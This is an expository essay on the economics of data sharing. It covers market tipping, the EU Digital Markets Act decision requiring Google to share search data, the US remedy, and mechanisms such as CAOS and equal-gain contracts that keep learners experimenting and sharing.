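Companies with unequal amounts of data have less reason to agree to share it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, find that a company gains from full sharing with a competitor only if the competitor has enough data to offer. The amount needed is higher when they compete on price than on quantity, because price competition is fiercer. A company with far more data than its rivals will therefore rarely want to pool with them, although a contract can adjust how much each receives so that all of them gain.

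Bhargava, Dubus, Ronayne and colleagues (2025), in *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, show that a smaller, specialist company may gain by giving its data, even for free, to a large technology company that enters its market.

### Markets that tip towards the firm with more data

If the larger company keeps its data, its lead may grow. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, study two companies that compete on quality, as search engines do, and take turns investing in it. Users move towards the better product, and a company with more users pays less for each improvement. Raising quality by x costs

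γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is the company's share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to improve quality, and α measures how much user data helps.

With γ = 1 and α = 0.4, a company with 80 per cent of users pays 0.165 to raise its quality by half a unit, while its rival with 20 per cent pays 0.285. (One unit of money is the revenue from all users in one period.) The leader can therefore match any improvement by its rival for less money.

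Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, given enough time, such a market almost always tips, so that one company gets all the users. With the numbers above, the market stays shared for 30 periods only if the initial difference in quality lies within a band that covers less than 7 per cent of the differences at which both companies start with some users. An entrant whose technology is no better than the incumbent's can win only if it has more than half of the users immediately after its first investment. Some entrants with better technology will therefore not try.

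Neither company invests much after the market has tipped. The loser expects the leader to match whatever it does, and the leader faces no threat. In one of Prüfer and Schottmüller's examples, the leader drives out its rival and then stops improving its own product. If quality declines without maintenance, the leader invests a little.

If a law makes both companies share their user data, each can improve its quality by x at a cost of γx²/2, the same cost it would face if it had served every user. This removes the leader's cost advantage, and both companies can stay in the market. With γ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.25, each company raises its quality by about 0.67 on every turn it takes, as long as both keep some users. Sharing doesn't always raise welfare, because two active companies pay for some of the same work. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's calculations, it tends to help when data matters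 a lot.

They find that required sharing doesn't weaken the leader's incentive to innovate. But they compare it with a market in which the leader hardly innovates, and they treat data as a free by-product of having users. The model can show that sharing removes a barrier to entry, but not how much sharing would discourage costly experiments, because it includes none whose results a rival could copy.

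### How much another company's clicks are worth

This theory matters for search only if a small engine would improve substantially with a larger one's data. Prüfer and Schottmüller cite McAfee and colleagues, who found that a search engine with more users improves faster and learns about new queries sooner. However, Chiou and Tucker found no loss of accuracy when search engines kept their logs for a shorter time. Prüfer and Schottmüller reply that Yahoo's policy change did not reduce the company's total click data, so the change is a poor test of the data's value.

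Both studies concern a search engine's own data. The gain from a rival's data could be larger, because a small engine never receives many of the queries that a large one handles, or smaller, because the rival's clicks come from users who saw a different page of results.

Sharing search data probably helps most with rare queries. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026), a trade publication's account of the European Commission's decision on Google, reports that 80 to 90 per cent of the distinct queries typed over 13 months each come from a single user. Search companies told the Commission that clicks on such queries were especially valuable. They also rated the importance of data on how long users look at results at 4.2 out of 5, although as likely recipients they had an interest in rating it highly.

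### The European duty

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules for large platforms that it designates as gatekeepers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give rival engines its data on queries, rankings, views and clicks, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The gatekeeper must first anonymise users' personal data.

Google opened a licensing programme in March 2024. By the time of the Commission's decision, the programme had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, which removed almost every rare query.

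On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified what Google must do instead. The table combines PPC Land's account with the Commission's official explanation of the decision, *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

| | Google's earlier offer | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct queries lost to the popularity filter | 90 to 100% | 10 to 20% |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As recent as Google's own, where feasible, but at least seven days |
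| Form of the data | Totals per quarter | Single searches, in daily batches, with clicks and viewing times |
| Location of users | Country | Region, where enough people search |
| Recipients | Search engines | Search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web |
| Longest period of access | Three years | Five years for each recipient |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries | Google's cost of sharing, plus a limited return on the capital used |

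A recipient must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It must pass an independent audit before it gets any data and again every year. It may use the data to improve its search service, but not to train general-purpose AI models or to systematically reproduce Google's results.

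A dispute over privacy will partly determine how much the data helps recipients. Google tested the Commission's draft rules and said it had linked queries to named people in less than two hours. The Commission replied that Google had selected extreme cases and had not shown that anyone could identify users on a large scale. The final rules are stricter than the draft in some respects. They allow a search to be released only if at least 1,000 signed-in users searched that day with the same language, location and type of device.

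The decision is binding but open to challenge in court, and Google must start sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The timetable gave Google until November 2026 to finish the dataset and until January to announce its prices. In October, the rival search engine DuckDuckGo complained that recipients must pass external audits while nobody outside Google has to check the costs and filtering figures Google reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). However, the decision lets the Commission audit the costs itself.

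### The American remedy

In the United States, a similar duty comes from an antitrust case, *United States v. Google*. Judge Amit Mehta issued the remedies on 2 September 2025. PPC Land reports that the court ordered Google to make data available at marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying it.

The American duty is a remedy in a lawsuit against one company, whereas the European duty, in Article 6(11), applies to any search engine that the EU designates as a gatekeeper, whether or not it has broken the law. The American duty was also less settled than the European one in the second half of 2026. After the Commission's July decision, Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary, still described the US courts as working on such remedies.

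### Does the duty discourage experiments?

Google's parent company, Alphabet, argued to the Commission that detailed data would let rivals copy the output of its algorithms and free-ride on its investment. It wanted a price based on what the data is worth to the buyer, and said a price based on cost would amount to expropriation. Rival companies answered that the data is a by-product of people using the service. Most opposed any profit margin for Google, and some wanted the data for free.

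The Commission answered that Google would "retain all incentives to innovate", because it has to share user data but not its algorithms. The Commission also expects the seven-day delay and the five-year limit to encourage recipients to build their own technology.

The word "all" is too strong. Suppose Google spends money to find out which page best answers a difficult query. Its rivals can later see that users clicked on that page, and the price they pay excludes the cost of Google's research. This is like the neighbour in the oil example paying for a copy of the drilling records but not for the well. If the companies compete for the same users, Google also loses part of the lead it would have gained. The American remedy has the same effect, and its price, unlike the European one, does not include a return on capital.

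However, the loss is likely to be small while Google is so dominant, because it gets most of the benefit of its own experiments. In the first oil example, suppose that ten sites have the same geology and one company owns nine of them. By the formula for the team's cut-off, it keeps drilling until its belief falls to 0.091, even if the owner of the tenth site sees every result for free. A company that owned all ten would continue to 0.083. If ten companies owned one site each, none of them would drill below 1/3. Google handles about 90 per cent of searches, so it resembles the owner of nine sites. (The comparison leaves out the users whom Google might lose to better-informed rivals.)

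The incentive would weaken as rivals grew, so the duty would discourage experiments most if it succeeded in making the market competitive. The decision partly allows for this. Google may charge more if it shows that its own use of the data can't cover the cost of collecting it, or if the recipient is very large. The Commission will also review the measures every two years.

The recipients' own experiments may change sooner. A small engine that can see how Google's users responded to a page has less reason to test that page on its own users. Testing less saves the engine money and spares its users some poor results, but engines that learn from the same clicks may end up with similar rankings. The data contains nothing about pages that Google never showed, so recipients keep their full incentive to try those. The ban on systematic copying supports this incentive if auditors can distinguish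 copying from learning.

The European duty should lower the barrier to entry more for established small engines than for start-ups, because start-ups must have 50,000 monthly users before they can get any data. Even an engine that improves with Google's data may struggle to win users, because Google may keep a reputation advantage like that of the incumbents in Aridor and colleagues' simulations.

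## Agreements that keep learners sharing and experimenting

A legal duty to share binds only the company that holds the data, and its rivals receive the data whether or not they run trials. Learners who want each other's results can instead agree to share only with those who also experiment and share. The two oil companies' agreement to follow the team optimum failed because a company that stopped early still saw its partner's results. The agreement might survive if the partner responded by stopping too or by withholding its results.

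### Stopping together

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the companies act only on their current belief, so they cannot use the first threat. Hörner, Klein and Rady drop this restriction in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*. In their model, all results are still public, and the players can change arms only at short, regular intervals.

The best equilibrium has two modes. In normal mode, everyone uses the risky arm as long as the belief is above a low cut-off. If anyone switches to the safe arm too early, the group enters punishment mode, in which everyone uses the safe arm unless the belief is very high. After each period of punishment, a public random draw may return the group to normal mode. The player who switched early follows the same rule as everyone else.

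Suppose the belief is just above the team's cut-off. If one player stops there, everyone else stops too, and she has no reason to go on alone, since a lone learner would have stopped earlier. She therefore faces the same choice as a team, between all N trials and none, and continues for as long as a team would.

This works only if the others really would stop, even after good recent results. They would in Bolton and Harris's model, where payoffs are noisy and continuous. The belief moves so little in a short period that it stays below the lone cut-off, where the safe arm is the best reply to others who use it. Hörner and colleagues prove that, if periods are short enough, the players can then get as close as they like to the team optimum, however impatient they are.

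When a single strike is conclusive, the companies can't punish anyone for stopping early at the lowest belief where anybody drills. Everybody will drill forever after a strike and stop after a dry period, no matter who stopped early. The companies therefore still give up at the same belief as a company drilling alone. But the threat of punishment can make them drill full-time until then, which raises each company's payoff in the first oil example from 1.147 to 1.177.

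When a success is good news but not proof, the players can reach the team optimum only if one success at the team's cut-off leaves the belief at or below the lone cut-off. In the oil example where a strike triples the odds, a strike at the team's cut-off of 0.128 lifts the belief to 0.31, above the lone cut-off of 0.162. By Hörner and colleagues' formula, the two companies can do no better than stopping at 0.153, which adds only about eight months of drilling compared with a lone company.

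Yet the companies get most of the possible benefit, because they drill full-time. At a belief of 0.25, each expects 1.606, close to the team optimum of 1.610. The punishments raise their share of the possible gain over working alone to about 90 per cent, from about 40 per cent with part-time drilling.

Larger groups can reach the team optimum more easily. If players are very patient, the team's cut-off is roughly the lone cut-off divided by N. A strike in this example roughly triples a low belief. Four patient companies could therefore reach the team optimum, but two or three could not, however patient they were.

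Guzman and Ventura (1998) showed earlier, in *A model of experimentation with information externalities*, that memory can help. In their model, players whose strategies ignore the past stop experimenting while further trials would still benefit the group. They proved that if players remember past actions and are patient enough, the efficient outcome can be an equilibrium. This result is like the folk theorem for repeated games, in which patient players sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it.

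Each company may doubt that the other would carry out these threats, because once the agreement is broken, both would do better to forget it and go back to drilling. The theory also allows many other equilibria, with average payoffs as low as the lone optimum, and the subjects in Hoelzemann and Klein's laboratory did not find the best one.

### Cutting off a member who stops

The punishment has to be this blunt because the results are public, so the other learners can deny information to a learner who breaks the agreement only by producing none. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) studies learners who see only their own results and decide whom to tell. There are no payments or binding contracts.

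Their mechanism, CAOS (Collaborating Agents with Optimistic Stopping), starts from a group algorithm that prescribes an arm for every member, assuming they all share information. Each round has five steps.

1. Each member compares what she can expect if she stays in the group with what she can expect if she leaves and learns alone. If staying is no better, she leaves for good.
2. The members who stay use the arms that the algorithm prescribes.
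3. They tell one another which arms they used.
4. Each member shares her reward only with those who revealed their arm and had used the right one.
5. Each member forwards the rewards she has just received to all the others who complied.

The "optimistic" part is the forecast in the first step, which works backwards from the last round and assumes that the largest group whose members would all rather stay will stay. Barnea and colleagues show that the forecast is correct if everyone follows the mechanism. Checking every possible subgroup takes a lot of computation, so they also offer a shortcut that considers only two cases, the full group and no group at all.

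The order of the third and fourth steps is essential. Take the two companies whose wells cost 1 and pay 10 with probability 0.2 at a good site, and which value next year's payoff at 0.9 of today's. Suppose they decide at the same time whether to drill, and their belief that the site is good has fallen to 0.22, below the 0.263 at which a lone company would have stopped.

If each company drills one more well, each loses 0.56 on average in the current year. A strike by either company would be worth 9 to each company that learns of it, because a good site earns 1 a year from next year on. The probability that at least one of the two wells strikes oil is 0.079, so the chance of a strike is worth 0.71 to each company. Each company therefore gains 0.15 on average by drilling as agreed, compared with nothing if it leaves. If both wells are dry, both companies stop.

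Now suppose that they exchanged rewards before revealing their arms. A company that didn't drill would save the 0.56 and still learn its partner's result, which is worth 0.40. The partner would then find out and expel it, but by then the company would have no further use for the group. Both companies would reason this way, so neither would drill. When they reveal their arms first, a company that hasn't drilled learns nothing from its partner and gains nothing, so it does better to drill.

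Without forwarding, a member could share her reward with only some of the others, leaving them with different beliefs and so influencing which of them stayed. When everyone forwards everything, all the members who complied end the round with the same information.

In this example, one strike settles whether the site is good, yet the companies keep drilling even when their confidence in the site is below the cut-off at which a lone company would stop. If results were public, no threat could keep them drilling that long. It is possible here because a company that leaves doesn't find out whether its partner strikes oil.

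CAOS therefore needs the members' choices of arms to be as secret as their rewards. If a company that had left could see its former partner's rig still working a year later, it could infer that the partner had struck oil. Jung and colleagues' free rider, who copies the arm that a UCB learner has used most, shows how much an outsider can gain from seeing actions alone. Software agents may be able to hide their choices from one another, but oil companies can't, because their rigs are visible.

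### What happens after a breach, and how much members gain

Following CAOS is a Nash equilibrium, but that result doesn't cover what members should do after someone breaks the rules, when they may know different things and disagree about who still belongs to the group. Barnea and colleagues therefore have each member report, at the start of every round, whether she knows of any past breach. If anyone reports one, all members learn alone from then on. At least two members know of any breach, so nobody can cover it up, and the mechanism becomes a subgame-perfect equilibrium. However, one breach ends the sharing for everyone. In the model nobody breaks a rule by accident, but a real group would have to distinguish cheating from a lost message.

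If the group algorithm prescribes the same arm to every member, no member's regret is higher under CAOS than it would be if everyone obeyed the algorithm. The table gives bounds for m members, K arms and T rounds. All of them omit constant factors, and those in the second and fourth rows also omit logarithmic factors. Δ is the gap in average reward between the best arm and another arm, and the bounds average over the possible sets of arms.

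| Group algorithm | Arms that members use | Bound on each member's regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | All the same | Sum over the worse arms of log T/(mΔ), plus K |
| Thompson sampling | All the same | √(KT/m) + K |
| Successive elimination, which drops arms once they are clearly worse | Members divide the remaining arms among themselves | K log T/(mΔ), for the smallest gap |
| Explore, then exploit | Each tests one fixed arm, then all use the apparent best | T^(2/3) × (K/m)^(1/3) |

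With 16 members, the part of the bound that grows with time is 16 times smaller than a lone learner's under UCB and four times smaller under Thompson sampling. The extra K arises because members who all move together must each try every arm, which they can avoid by dividing the arms among themselves.

But dividing the work can break up the group. Barnea and colleagues imagine an algorithm for ten members that picks one at random as a victim. If a lone learner's regret is R, the victim's is 2R and each of the others' is about 0.22R. The average is 0.4R, but the victim does better by leaving as soon as she learns her role. The algorithm then picks another victim from the remaining nine, who also leaves, and this repeats until all of them are learning alone. For algorithms that treat members differently, CAOS therefore guarantees only that nobody's regret exceeds the total for a learner who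 always had the worst assignment in the group.

### When nobody can check the results

Barnea and colleagues assume that members can withhold which arms they pulled and what rewards they received but can't fake this information, for instance because the environment signs every record. If members could fake it, one could skip a trial and report a made-up result.

Other researchers propose checking each member's data against the others'. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (2023) describes a mechanism that corrupts the data each member receives, more heavily the further her report is from everyone else's. It works for estimating the average of normally distributed data.

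*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of data. Its mechanism picks a random data point from the other members' submissions and uses a member's data to predict what share of the others' remaining data lies below that point. The worse the prediction, the lower her reward. If the others are honest, she does best on average by being honest too, and she does better still by submitting more genuine data. In the experiments, members who padded their data with the output of generative models got lower rewards.

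Both mechanisms assume that all members draw their data from the same source. They also work better with large samples than with rare events, because it would be hard to tell a single invented oil strike from a real one by comparing it with other companies' dry wells.

### Dividing data between rivals

Unlike the members of a CAOS group, rivals lose when their competitors learn, so they need an agreement that limits how much each one gains on the others. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proposes one for firms that compete on the quality of their predictions, such as websites that recommend hotels.

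In their model, a firm with N records has precision P(N), which is the probability that a customer who visits the firm accepts its offer. More precise firms also attract more visitors. Firm i's market share is

P(Nᵢ)^r / [P(N₁)^r + … + P(Nₘ)^r + P₀],

where r measures how strongly customers respond to precision and P₀ stands for firms outside the agreement. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, which is the probability that a new customer buys from it.

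In an equal-gain contract, every firm's profit rises by the same percentage. This happens exactly when every firm's precision rises by the same factor, which keeps their relative market shares constant. The best such contract for the firms gives the firm with the most data all the others' records, and gives each of the others just enough data to raise its precision by the same factor.

For example, let P(N) = N/(N + 1), with N in thousands of records, r = 1 and no outside firms. Firm A has 2,000 records and firm B has 1,000, so their precisions are 0.667 and 0.5. With all 3,000 records, A's precision rises by 12.5 per cent to 0.75. B's precision must therefore also rise by 12.5 per cent, to 0.5625, which requires 1,286 records in total. The table also shows what happens if one of the firms declares less data than it has.

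| | A's records | B's records | A's chance of a sale | B's chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 2,000 | 1,000 | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| Equal-gain contract | 3,000 | 1,286 | 42.9% | 24.1% |
| Everything shared | 3,000 | 3,000 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Equal-gain, A declares 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,471 | 41.8% | 26.3% |
| Equal-gain, B declares 500 | 2,500 | 1,056 | 41.6% | 21.5% |

Sharing everything gives the two firms the highest combined total, but firm A would refuse because it would lose its advantage. Under the equal-gain contract, both firms do better than they would without sharing.

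If A hides some of its records to keep B weak, it ends up with a stronger rival. A's dataset looks smaller, and extra data improve a small dataset proportionally more than a large one, so B's data seem to help A more than they really do. The contract then gives B an equally large improvement. If B hides records, A has less to gain, and B receives almost nothing. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that under-reporting never benefits a firm when each extra record adds less precision than the one before. Firms can't over-report because they must send copies of the records they declare to a trusted pool, which distributes the shares.

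To estimate the gains, they used hotel bookings from Expedia. They trained models to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would book from, and measured how accuracy rose with the number of records. They then divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. The contract raised profits by 8 to 68 per cent. The gains were largest when the prediction was difficult and the firms started with similar amounts of data.

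The measured accuracy did not have perfectly diminishing returns, so the proof does not strictly apply. Even so, a firm that lied alone could gain at most 0.038 per cent, and when two firms lied, neither could gain more than 1.42 per cent. The accuracy figures were measured, but the model generates the customers' response and the firms' profits, so the 8 to 68 per cent is not a forecast for any actual market.

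### Paying for new data with data

An equal-gain contract divides records that the firms already have and does not itself pay for new trials, but it can change how much an additional record is worth to each firm. In the example, 100 more records would raise A's chance of a sale by 0.9 percentage points without the contract but by only 0.6 with it. For B, the increase would be 1.6 points without the contract and 2.0 with it. If firms expected to sign such a contract, the leader would have less reason to collect data and the smaller firm would have more.

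Other agreements reward data collection directly. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) studies groups that train a common model, and shows that simply giving every member the trained model can eliminate all the benefits of sharing. The paper proposes adjusting the accuracy of the model each member receives to give members a reason to contribute more data.

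*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for groups, such as hospitals, that can't sell their records. Each pair swaps records one for one until the member with fewer records has shared all of them. Suppose that a record costs 10 to collect and that access to t records is worth 200√t to a hospital. A lone hospital collects 100 records. If two hospitals share everything, they still collect only 100 between them, because neither wants to pay for more. If they swap one for one, a hospital that collects one record fewer loses access to two, so in the best equilibrium each collects 200 and has access to 400, which also maximises their joint payoff.

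Every member prefers this equilibrium to any other, but the hospitals could settle on a worse one. If each collects only 50, neither gains by collecting more, because the other has no more to swap. Hakim and colleagues therefore have the members report their costs and benefits to a mechanism that selects the best equilibrium. They show that no member gains by lying.

### What each agreement depends on

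| | Stopping together | CAOS | Equal-gain contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learners must observe | Everyone's arms and results | Proof of members' arms and rewards, which outsiders can't see | The number of records each firm has, and how precision rises with data |
| Who enforces it | The learners, by experimenting less | The members, by withholding results | A trusted pool that collects and hands out records |
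| What happens when a member leaves | Everyone stops experimenting, for a time or for good | The leaver learns alone. The others may continue, but a breach can end the group | The model covers a single exchange, after which firms keep what they received |

CAOS is the best suited of the three to rewarding new trials, because its members can lose access after every round. Under the contract, a firm that has received the records loses nothing by leaving. Firms could renew the contract every year and exclude anyone who had stopped collecting data, but each would then have to decide whether the next exchange justified collecting new records.

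CAOS would need changes before rivals could use it. Its first step compares staying with leaving and assumes that a member's payoff depends only on what she herself knows. For a rival, every reward she shares also helps a competitor, so she might leave while the group still has much to learn.
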